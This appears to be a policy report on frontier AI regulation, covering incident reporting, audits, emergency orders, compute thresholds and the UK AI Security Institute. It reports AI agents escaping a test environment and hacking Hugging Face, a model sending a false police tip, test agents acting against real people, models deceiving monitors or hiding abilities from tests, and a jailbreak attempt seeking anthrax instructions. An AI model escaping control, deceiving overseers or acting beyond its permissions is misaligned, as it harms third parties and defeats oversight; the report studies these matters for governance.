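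Written promises let outsiders notice when a company breaks them. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on losing control of a model. Anyone can see that a document is missing, but finding an error in a published one usually takes inside knowledge. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) had predicted that enforcement of SB 53 would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance.

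Whistleblowers are therefore important, but the California law protects fewer of them than it seems to. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the new protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may warn the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. An engineer in another department who finds the same evidence has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The restriction seems hard to justify, since the people best placed to notice what a risk team has missed often work outside it.

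### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It was the first big test of incident reporting under California's SB 53, and the law did not require a report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California, the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

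The definition in AGORA's text makes that unsurprising. A "critical safety incident" is any of these:

- Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

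Nobody reported deaths or injuries, and the known damage was far below the level of a catastrophe, so only the deception clause comes close to applying. Lawyers could dispute whether a security test is "designed to elicit" deception, and a company that wanted to stay silent would have a reasonable argument. The definition mostly covers disasters, but a government that wants early warning needs reports of near misses. New York's shorter deadline would have changed nothing, because its list of incidents is the same. The public risk reports would not have helped either, because companies must publish them only when they release a model, and OpenAI was still testing these models.

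OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for behavior that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. In November, California's governor released recommendations to expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. These recommendations would need new legislation to become general duties.

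EU law has a similar gap. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An escape that a company stops in time has none of these results, and a theft of confidential data may have none either. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that goes further. Signatories promise to report, within five days, serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own weights elsewhere. That wording fits the Hugging Face break-in better than California's does, but a company that has not signed can still rely on the Act's narrower definition.

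Developers also seem to have missed incidents of their own. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the break-in became public, the industry quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. One company's disclosure can therefore lead others to search their own records, even without a regulator.

Matias and Zhang would also extend reporting to less powerful models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading program that adapts as it moves between devices. California encourages but does not require reports about models below the frontier. If anyone can download a model, its developer may never learn how people use it, so reports would also have to come from victims, hosting companies and security researchers.

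### A false tip to the police

The second event did far less damage but shows a different weakness: slow detection and reporting. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Fortune reported that a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. But it took two months to detect and report the tip, which the police called unacceptable.

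The deadlines in the California and New York laws would not have shortened the time it took to notice, because neither law sets a time limit for discovery. California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers an incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which at least prevents a company from delaying its report by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. The tip would also have fallen far below both laws' thresholds, and OpenAI's proposed amendment would probably not cover it, because a false tip need not defeat anyone's security or expose confidential information.

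A duty to monitor would address the delay more directly. A law could require developers to record what their agents do on outside systems and to check those records within, say, a week. This would cost money and raise privacy questions, but the developer is often the only party that can connect an odd event to a model. The police received the tip immediately but had no obvious way to know an AI had written it. California allows members of the public to report critical safety incidents, but people can't report an AI incident that looks to them like ordinary spam.

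Requiring a report for every false message would be excessive. A reasonable rule might require companies to log small incidents, report them in batches, and send an urgent report only if a pattern emerges or the harm is serious. A regulator could then see whether models were taking unauthorized actions more often.

### Reports that nobody has to read

California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. The law also requires the office to set up a secure channel for the confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but does not expressly require anyone to review them. New York's law has the same omission. These summaries could be the earliest warning a state gets, because companies often use a model internally before releasing it.

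Having too few staff to investigate reports can cancel out the benefit of a short reporting deadline. Suppose a wider definition brings in 30 reports a month, and an agency's staff can investigate 20. After a year, the backlog is 120 reports, which would take six months to clear. A report filed in three days instead of 15 arrives 12 days sooner, then waits six months. The agency can sort reports by urgency, but staff still have to read each one closely enough to sort it. A legislature that widens the definition therefore has to pay for more staff or accept that many reports will go unread. New York plans to recover the cost of its new office from large developers, in proportional shares.

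The number of reports is also hard to interpret. Suppose 40 incidents occur in a year, developers detect half, and 5 percent of those meet the legal definition, so the state receives one report. If it receives two the next year, the models may have become more dangerous, or developers may have started monitoring more closely. To tell these apart, an agency needs to know how much monitoring each developer does and how many AI agents it runs.

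California's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, so the public has had little official evidence on how well the system works. The Carnegie report led by Scott Singer says that hypothetical dangers became documented ones during the law's first year. It also treats several basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The law's one clear effect has been to serve as a model for New York and Illinois. But the best-known incident of the year became public because a company chose to reveal it.

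### Letting outsiders check

Auditors can examine evidence that a company can't safely publish. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside examination of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how far to trust an audit's conclusions:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI.
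- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The break-in helps explain why an audit's access and scope matter. Even an excellent audit would have missed the models involved if it covered only OpenAI's released products. An audit of the whole company would have had a better chance of catching the danger, because it could have covered how staff isolated and monitored agents during internal tests. It still might have missed the danger if the auditors shared the staff's assumptions.

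Illinois requires a yearly audit, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audit is meant to confirm that companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could therefore correctly approve a company that set itself very modest standards and met them. New York's legislature originally passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

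A year is also a long time between audits. If a measured capability doubles every three months, the company's best model at the next audit will be 16 times as capable on that measure. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews, and software would continuously monitor things that change quickly. This approach is more demanding than the Illinois audit but better suited to the technology.

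Auditors also need oversight. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new California laws. One starts a process for setting audit standards, and the other bars unregistered people and firms from conducting AI audits. Virginia is studying a licensing system. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations on each set of accounts, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. The example is only partly reassuring, because fear of ruin did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving those books.

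Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, observe waiting periods when they move to or from industry, and work under standard terms, so that companies can't pick a lenient auditor. They would also create a body to audit the auditors, and they call for urgent research into alternatives to companies paying for their own audits. These rules can reduce bias, but they can't provide enough skilled auditors. If a state makes audits mandatory before there are enough good auditors, the audits may produce a lot of paperwork but little assurance.

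### Which unknowns do these tools reduce?

Capability tests, release reports and audits mostly reduce uncertainty about what current models can do. Tests give direct evidence, release reports make it available to others, and audits make it more credible. All three become less useful when a model hides its abilities or when evaluators overlook a kind of danger.

Incident reports are most useful for learning what harm models cause, because they show what happens when models interact with real systems and people. They can also reveal capabilities that no one tested for. But if the law requires reports only for death, injury or catastrophic risk, officials learn least about the harms that are common enough to study.

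The laws reveal least about what later models will do, and when. Officials who read the summaries of risks from internal use can get a few months' notice of what may soon reach the public. Neither the California nor the New York law requires companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research. California's November recommendations include more transparency about automated AI research, which would help.

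A tool's value also depends on whether its findings could change a decision. In the earlier example of three policy mixes, suppose the probabilities are again 60 percent for slow progress, 30 percent for fast progress with early warnings and 10 percent for fast progress with sudden harm. The triggered mix is best, with an expected loss of 12.6. If a tool reliably revealed in advance whether progress would be slow, the government could choose disclosure alone when it would be, which would cut the expected loss to 10.8. If a tool instead revealed whether harm would be sudden, the government could choose licensing in time, which would cut the expected loss to 10.6. The first tool would therefore be worth 1.8 and the second 2.0, before their own costs.

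If the legislature had ruled out licensing, however, the second tool would be worth nothing, because the government would choose the triggered mix whatever the tool revealed and would only learn sooner that its powers would take effect too late.

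## How strict should binding rules be, and what should trigger them?

Evidence about a dangerous model is of little use to a regulator who has no power to act on it. A legislature can grant that power in several strengths. From weakest to strongest, it can:

- make a company follow its own safety framework
- set a standard that every covered company must meet
- let an official order one company to correct a fault
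- let an official stop a model in an emergency
- forbid training or release without a license

Stronger powers generally require the regulator to know more, or to know it sooner. They also change what happens when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Under a system of orders, the developer can carry on because the regulator has no case against it, whereas a licensing system makes the developer wait until it can show that the model is safe.

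### A company's own rules and the government's

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework and follow it, but the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the bill set no particular standards for the contents. An official enforcing the law only has to compare a company's conduct with its promises and doesn't have to judge how dangerous its models are.

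The EU's AI Act sets broad standards for everyone. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) calls these duties the main exception to a general lack of formal rules on testing. The Act does not define how much testing or security is enough, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 fills part of that gap. Companies that sign the Code promise to define levels of risk, to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it in the EU, and to proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. In both cases the developer first judges whether the risk is acceptable, so the AI Office needs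 enough expertise to recognize when that judgment is poor.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the government write more of the rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July, and Trahan's office revised it on November 19. Under the July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review them every year. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI supports mandatory outside audits of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

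Under the July text, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $50 billion and it might cause a $1 trillion disaster. The safeguards pass if they keep the probability of disaster below 5 percent. Verifiers who disagree about that probability could reach opposite verdicts, and the developer chooses which one to hire. The test also permits a 4 percent chance of disaster, which many people would find intolerable however large the benefits.

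A simpler standard would tell companies what to do, such as keeping model weights on isolated computers. Inspectors can check that without estimating any probability, but the regulator has to know in advance which practices work, and the list will go out of date. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups demanded that the government, not the companies, set binding standards. The letter did not specify what the standards should contain, which is harder to decide than who should set them.

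### Orders to correct or stop a model

A corrective order applies to one company, so the regulator has to know what that company is doing wrong and what would fix it. In the EU, the Commission can tell a developer to reduce a systemic risk once an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and can fine a developer that refuses.

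The FRONTIER Act would leave most corrections to the verifiers. After a verifier recommends a change, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether it is adequate. The July text penalizes a developer that fails to respond, but it does not directly penalize one that responds and declines to make the change. The Under Secretary could close this gap through the regulations the bill calls for on when corrections become mandatory.

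Emergency powers are for dangers that can't wait for this exchange. The July text lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk":

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
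2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary has to issue a final order before then, with a written finding.
4. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.

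If the developer waits until the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30, only five days remain to issue the final order. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones can lead to 10 years in prison.

Because the order is short, the Secretary can act on fairly weak evidence, while a permanent ban would need a much stronger case. Suppose a suspension costs $100 million a day and would prevent a $1 trillion disaster. A 45-day order is worth its cost if the chance of that disaster during those days is above 0.45 percent.

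The bill is less clear than it looks about how much danger an emergency order requires. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on large ones. Three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident involve no actual harm, and one is loss of control of a model, which would probably cover the break-in at Hugging Face. An emergency order, by contrast, requires a risk of harm on the catastrophic scale that California's law also uses. However, the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a lawyer could argue that the risk must exist now but the harm can come much later. A company would argue that the harm must be close too, and the courts might need longer than 45 days to decide.

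Other proposals share the idea. Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers and require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the SAFE AI Act, which would combine frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties with a power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Its sponsors published the outline on November 19 while still drafting the bill. The Governor of California's recommendations, released on November 18, include state-set standards and a shutdown power. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according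 to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

A shutdown order works only on computers controlled by someone bound by the order. The FRONTIER Act's orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps them, and would extend to modified versions of the model. They would do little about copies that other people have already downloaded, so for models with public weights, the decision that matters comes before release.

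### Permission before training or release

A license is the only one of these powers that stops a model by default. To license training, the regulator has to rely on forecasts, because the model does not exist yet and the regulator can know little beyond the developer's plans, security and record. The regulator also has to find out who is training models. An earlier U.S. Senate bill would have given a single AI Safety Review Office oversight of frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. A license to release lets officials test the finished model, but by then someone could steal it, or the developer could already be using it internally.

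The federal government has so far rejected licensing. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 ruled out mandatory licenses and relies on voluntary cooperation, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The order gives the government access to certain models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill, comes closer to licensing. The Department of Energy would have to begin testing models within 90 days of the bill becoming law, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that released a covered model without complying with the program would pay at least $1 million a day, according to the software company ObjectSecurity. Developers would have to take part in the tests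 and supply information, but their models would not have to pass. The bill's text then requires a plan, based on the results, that recommends standards and licensing requirements. This order makes sense under uncertainty because officials would learn what the tests can detect before deciding what developers must prove. But a model with alarming results could still go on sale while Congress considered the plan.

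A deadline can also weaken a license. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires a federal evaluation before release. The evaluators can't block a release, and the developer can go ahead if they don't finish in time. If they can handle eight models a year and companies release 20, 12 will go out without a completed evaluation. Without a deadline, those 12 would have to wait, and the backlog would grow every year. The Institute suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government staff might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private assessment industry.

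The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model. This resembles a license but is really a register, since the Under Secretary would have no power to reject a complete and truthful statement because of the model's risks. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A register is still useful because officials need to know whom they are regulating.

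### Suing after harm

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The break-in had fallen below SB 53's reporting threshold, but a lawsuit can address much smaller harms.

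A court has to establish what happened and whether the developer should have foreseen it, but unlike a regulator, it doesn't have to predict what the next model will do. The Hugging Face case is unusually easy to trace because OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. Foreseeability may be harder to prove, since a developer can argue that nobody had seen hundreds of AI agents join an attack before. That defense weakens after each public incident, so a lawsuit can raise the standard of care even when legislators do nothing.

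Liability also needs no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it can reach a small company with a cheap model. Its limits are the ones in Shavell's model. OpenAI could probably pay for the damage at Hugging Face easily, so the suit is little evidence of whether liability can deter the worst cases.

### What counts as training compute?

Legislators also have to decide which models and companies a rule covers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that disagreements over definitions and scope can look minor but have often held up legislation.

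Most frontier AI laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as their initial trigger. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. California and the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. Compute is attractive as a trigger because a company can estimate it before training, and because more of it tends to produce a more capable model.

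The rule for counting matters as much as the number. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ for later training, such as reinforcement learning. The total is

$$8 \times 10^{25} + 3 \times 10^{25} = 1.1 \times 10^{26}$$

Pretraining alone would leave the model 20 percent below the American threshold, but California and the FRONTIER Act also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which puts it over. The EU's threshold covers the model either way.

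Even with full counting, this model becomes a frontier model only two-thirds of the way through its later training. A developer that stopped slightly earlier, at 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, would avoid the rule and have almost the same product. The small difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggests that later training can also improve a model a great deal per operation.

Compute totals can leave out some of the training a model benefits from. A small model can learn from a large model's answers and acquire many of its skills with far less compute. The EU counts the operations used to generate such training data, but the FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention them. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If they halved it every year, the model in the example would need only about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, and neither American threshold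 would cover it.

### Compute at run time

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, try a task many times or work alongside copies of itself. None of these thresholds includes the computing power used this way.

Running a model can take very little computation compared with training it. A model typically needs about two operations per active parameter (one of the numbers it uses to produce an answer) for each token, a short piece of text. With 100 billion active parameters, an agent that works through 10 million tokens uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A thousand such attempts use 2 × 10²¹, or 0.002 percent of the 10²⁶ threshold, and can make at least one success almost certain even when each attempt rarely succeeds.

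Adding run-time compute to the total would not solve this. A popular chatbot would soon exceed any threshold by answering billions of harmless questions, while a criminal's thousand attempts would add very little to it. It makes more sense to give models many attempts and plenty of computing power in capability tests, and to require a new test when a developer gives a model much more of either.

### Models that never go on sale

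Release is easy to observe and triggers many duties, but it comes too late for some of the most serious risks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing, and an AI system that automates a company's own research may never be released.

Mehta notes that some of the EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk apply during development, but tools a company builds purely for its own use remain largely outside formal regulation. A developer could respond to strict release rules by keeping its strongest model in-house, where it would face less scrutiny and could still speed up the company's research.

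The American proposals go further. Like California's law, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send regular summaries of risks from internal use. Its verifiers would also have to examine internal use, and an emergency order could stop it. The coalition behind the September letter wants outsiders to examine models before internal deployment too. For the rule to work, the regulator has to know when a test model becomes a working tool. This change is gradual, so a date of first internal use is easy to dispute. A clearer trigger might be the first time a model can act outside an isolated test environment or change the company's own code.

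### Revenue and measured capability

Legislators use revenue to spare small companies, but revenue measures whether a company can afford a rule and not whether its models are dangerous. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill counts AI spending as well. Both amounts cover the previous 36 months:

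| Tier | Revenue above | AI spending of at least | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | None | Release reports, incident reports |
| Large | $50 million | $1 billion | Framework, yearly audit, summaries of internal risk |
| Very large | $5 billion | $10 billion | Ongoing outside verification |

In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Scott Franklin defends tying the bill's requirements to research and development spending as a way to focus on the few companies that build the most powerful models. Spending tracks danger more closely than revenue does. But a company has to exceed both a spending threshold and a revenue threshold, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents but would not need a framework, an audit or summaries of internal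 risk. That is a strange result for a bill that addresses internal use, and Congress could fix it by dropping the revenue condition.

Measured capability is closer to what a regulator cares about. Developers' own safety frameworks already require tighter safeguards when a model passes certain tests. The main drawback is that a model's capability is unknown until someone tests it, so a capability trigger depends on an earlier trigger that makes testing compulsory. The tests can also understate what a model can do.

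California's proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement would cover what the governor's office describes as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input. Read literally, that description would exclude a company whose engineer approved each design after a brief look. A more useful trigger might be the share of research decisions that staff reverse, or how much progress slows when the company turns off its AI tools for a week. Companies could manipulate either measure, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that even honest observers would disagree about the results.

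### How many false alarms is a miss worth?

A low threshold catches more dangerous models but also imposes costs on more safe ones. The right balance depends on what the threshold triggers. A duty is worth imposing on a model if

$$p > \frac{c}{e\,H}$$

where *p* is the probability that the model will cause a disaster without the duty, *H* is the cost of the disaster, *e* is the share of that expected harm the duty prevents, and *c* is the cost of the duty, including delay.

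Suppose *H* is $100 billion. A reporting duty costs $5 million and prevents 5 percent of the harm, so it is worth imposing when *p* is above 0.1 percent. A license costs $2 billion and prevents half the harm, so it is worth requiring when *p* is above 4 percent. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion instead, both thresholds are 100 times lower. People who disagree about the size of the harm can therefore agree that reporting should start at a much lower probability than licensing. A law with a single threshold for every duty will probably be too strict for some duties or too lax for others.

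A regulator can also use two triggers in sequence, first a compute threshold and then a capability test. In a hypothetical group of 100 new models, five are dangerous. Ten models exceed 10²⁶ operations, including three of the dangerous ones, and 40 exceed 10²⁵, including four. The capability test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones.

| Trigger for strict rules | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Safe models caught |
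|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁶ | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Above 10²⁵ | 4 | 1 | 36 |
| Above 10²⁵, then a failed capability test | 3.6 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The combination is better than the 10²⁶ threshold on both kinds of error, although it requires paying for 40 tests. Its advantage depends heavily on the test's accuracy. If models hid their abilities and the test caught only half of the dangerous models tested, the combination would catch two and miss three, which is worse than the simple threshold. A regulator who suspects this could apply basic security rules to every model above 10²⁶, whatever the test result, and use the test only to decide on further restrictions.

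### Who can change a threshold, and how fast?

Any fixed number will become outdated, so the power to change it is part of the rule.

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | Three months for objections, or six if either extends the period |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Usually the January after a bill passes |
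| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The Under Secretary, but only upward | At least 180 days after the final regulation |

The EU's system is the most flexible. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach justify it, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. These case-by-case decisions correct some misses and false alarms without changing the general rule, but they require staff who can defend them against a well-funded company.

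Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, and must consider doing so at least every two years, but lowering any of them would take an act of Congress. The Under Secretary must take improvements in algorithms into account, but these let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. Inflation and growing budgets are reasons to raise the other two. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow", and the limit does protect small companies from an ambitious regulator. But it also prevents the regulator from lowering a threshold, which is the correction a safety regulator is most likely to need. Congress could allow changes in both directions and require its own approval for a large reduction.

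The 180-day waiting period is also long, since a capability that doubles every three months roughly quadruples in that time. Delay gives companies time to prepare for new duties, but it is less justified when they only have to report what they already know.

### Buffers that adjust themselves

In July 2026, Mehta proposed making some of these adjustments routine by borrowing from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Under Basel III, banks with riskier assets must hold more capital. Under Mehta's proposal, developers would need larger safety "buffers" for riskier AI systems that they use internally, such as network isolation, limits on tools, slower deployment and independent audits.

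Three measures would set the size of the buffer. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

$$ECAR = C \times A \times R$$

*C* is the model's effective training compute. *A* is its autonomy, rated from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry so far, and *R* is its reach into other systems, rated the same way. With 10²⁶ operations, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.01, a model scores 8 × 10²³. If the developer connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.5, the score becomes 4 × 10²⁵. An ordinary compute threshold would miss this 50-fold increase because it involves no further training. Mehta would set a minimum value of *R* for very capable models, so that an isolated one does not count as harmless.

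The second measure is how many hours experts have spent attacking the model, with hours counting for more when the testers are independent or have deeper access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers who can only send the model questions count as 200, while 250 hours with full access count as 250. The third measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Little testing or inconsistent behavior means a larger buffer.

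The buffers would also grow when the whole industry advances quickly and shrink when progress slows. An official would make the decision, guided by a public index of recent progress, and explain it publicly. If a model crossed a preset danger level in a test, controls would tighten immediately. Mehta argues that moving thresholds are harder to game than fixed ones, because a company can't plan a release to fall just below a threshold that may move. Rules that relax when progress slows might also survive changes of government better than rules that only tighten.

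The relative scale for autonomy seems to work against this purpose, because the most autonomous model always scores 1, even if it is far more autonomous than last year's leader. If every company's agents improved together, their scores would stay the same. Mehta's index includes other signals, such as benchmark results, that might reflect the change, but a fixed scale would show it directly.

Banks have found ways to make their assets look safer on paper, and AI companies could do the same with these scores. Basel III's final reforms limit the benefit by requiring a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 percent of the result from a standard method. Mehta similarly proposes that AI companies publish their own score beside a standard one and that auditors have the right to check both.

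Mehta acknowledges several limits to the comparison with banking. No accounting identity ties a model's scores together, so auditors cannot check them as they would a balance sheet. Markets provide constant information about a bank's health but not about an AI laboratory's safety. AI progresses over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years, and AI has no equivalent of a central bank to rescue everyone after a model escapes. In response to the objection that precise-looking ratios could give false assurance, Mehta proposes testing the measures in pilot exercises before anyone relies on them. The scheme would start as voluntary because neither of the US agencies Mehta suggests as hosts can currently compel developers to report AI incidents. In the meantime, a regulator could use the scores to decide which models to inspect first, since an error there would waste some of the inspectors'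 time but would not lead to the approval of a dangerous model.

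## What do public money and public bodies add?

Officials can't interpret a capability test or decide whether to suspend a model unless they understand the technology. To understand it, a government has to pay for skilled staff and computers and get access to the models.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers evaluations since then. The institute could start quickly partly because it hired people who already knew the work. Its chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of the department that runs it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology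 (DSIT, 2026). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, then turning to a custom algorithm when it refused.

The institute had a budget of £66 million for 2025/26. DSIT (2025) then planned £60 million a year until 2029/30, about 0.4 percent of the department's research budget and enough "to maintain current operations". In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread evenly over the four years to 2029/30, this would raise the yearly budget to £90 million.

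Most of what the AI Security Institute learns concerns present models. In April 2026, for example, it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Some of its work also tracks how quickly models with downloadable weights catch up with closed ones. It found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If that pattern holds, a government that sees a dangerous hacking skill in a closed model may have only four months before anyone can download something similar.

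The AI Security Institute's tests have also revealed harm directly, though unintentionally. When the first Trends Report came out, the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organizations. A public laboratory therefore needs to contain its tests as carefully as a company does.

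Ministers seem to listen to the institute. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter in which it warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The letter also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute stressed that it was highly uncertain, but its view is still useful to a government because it comes from people who have tested the models and have no product to sell.

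The institute's main weakness is that it can't compel a developer to share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report from September that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, but a company can release a model in less time than that, and testing is most useful before release.

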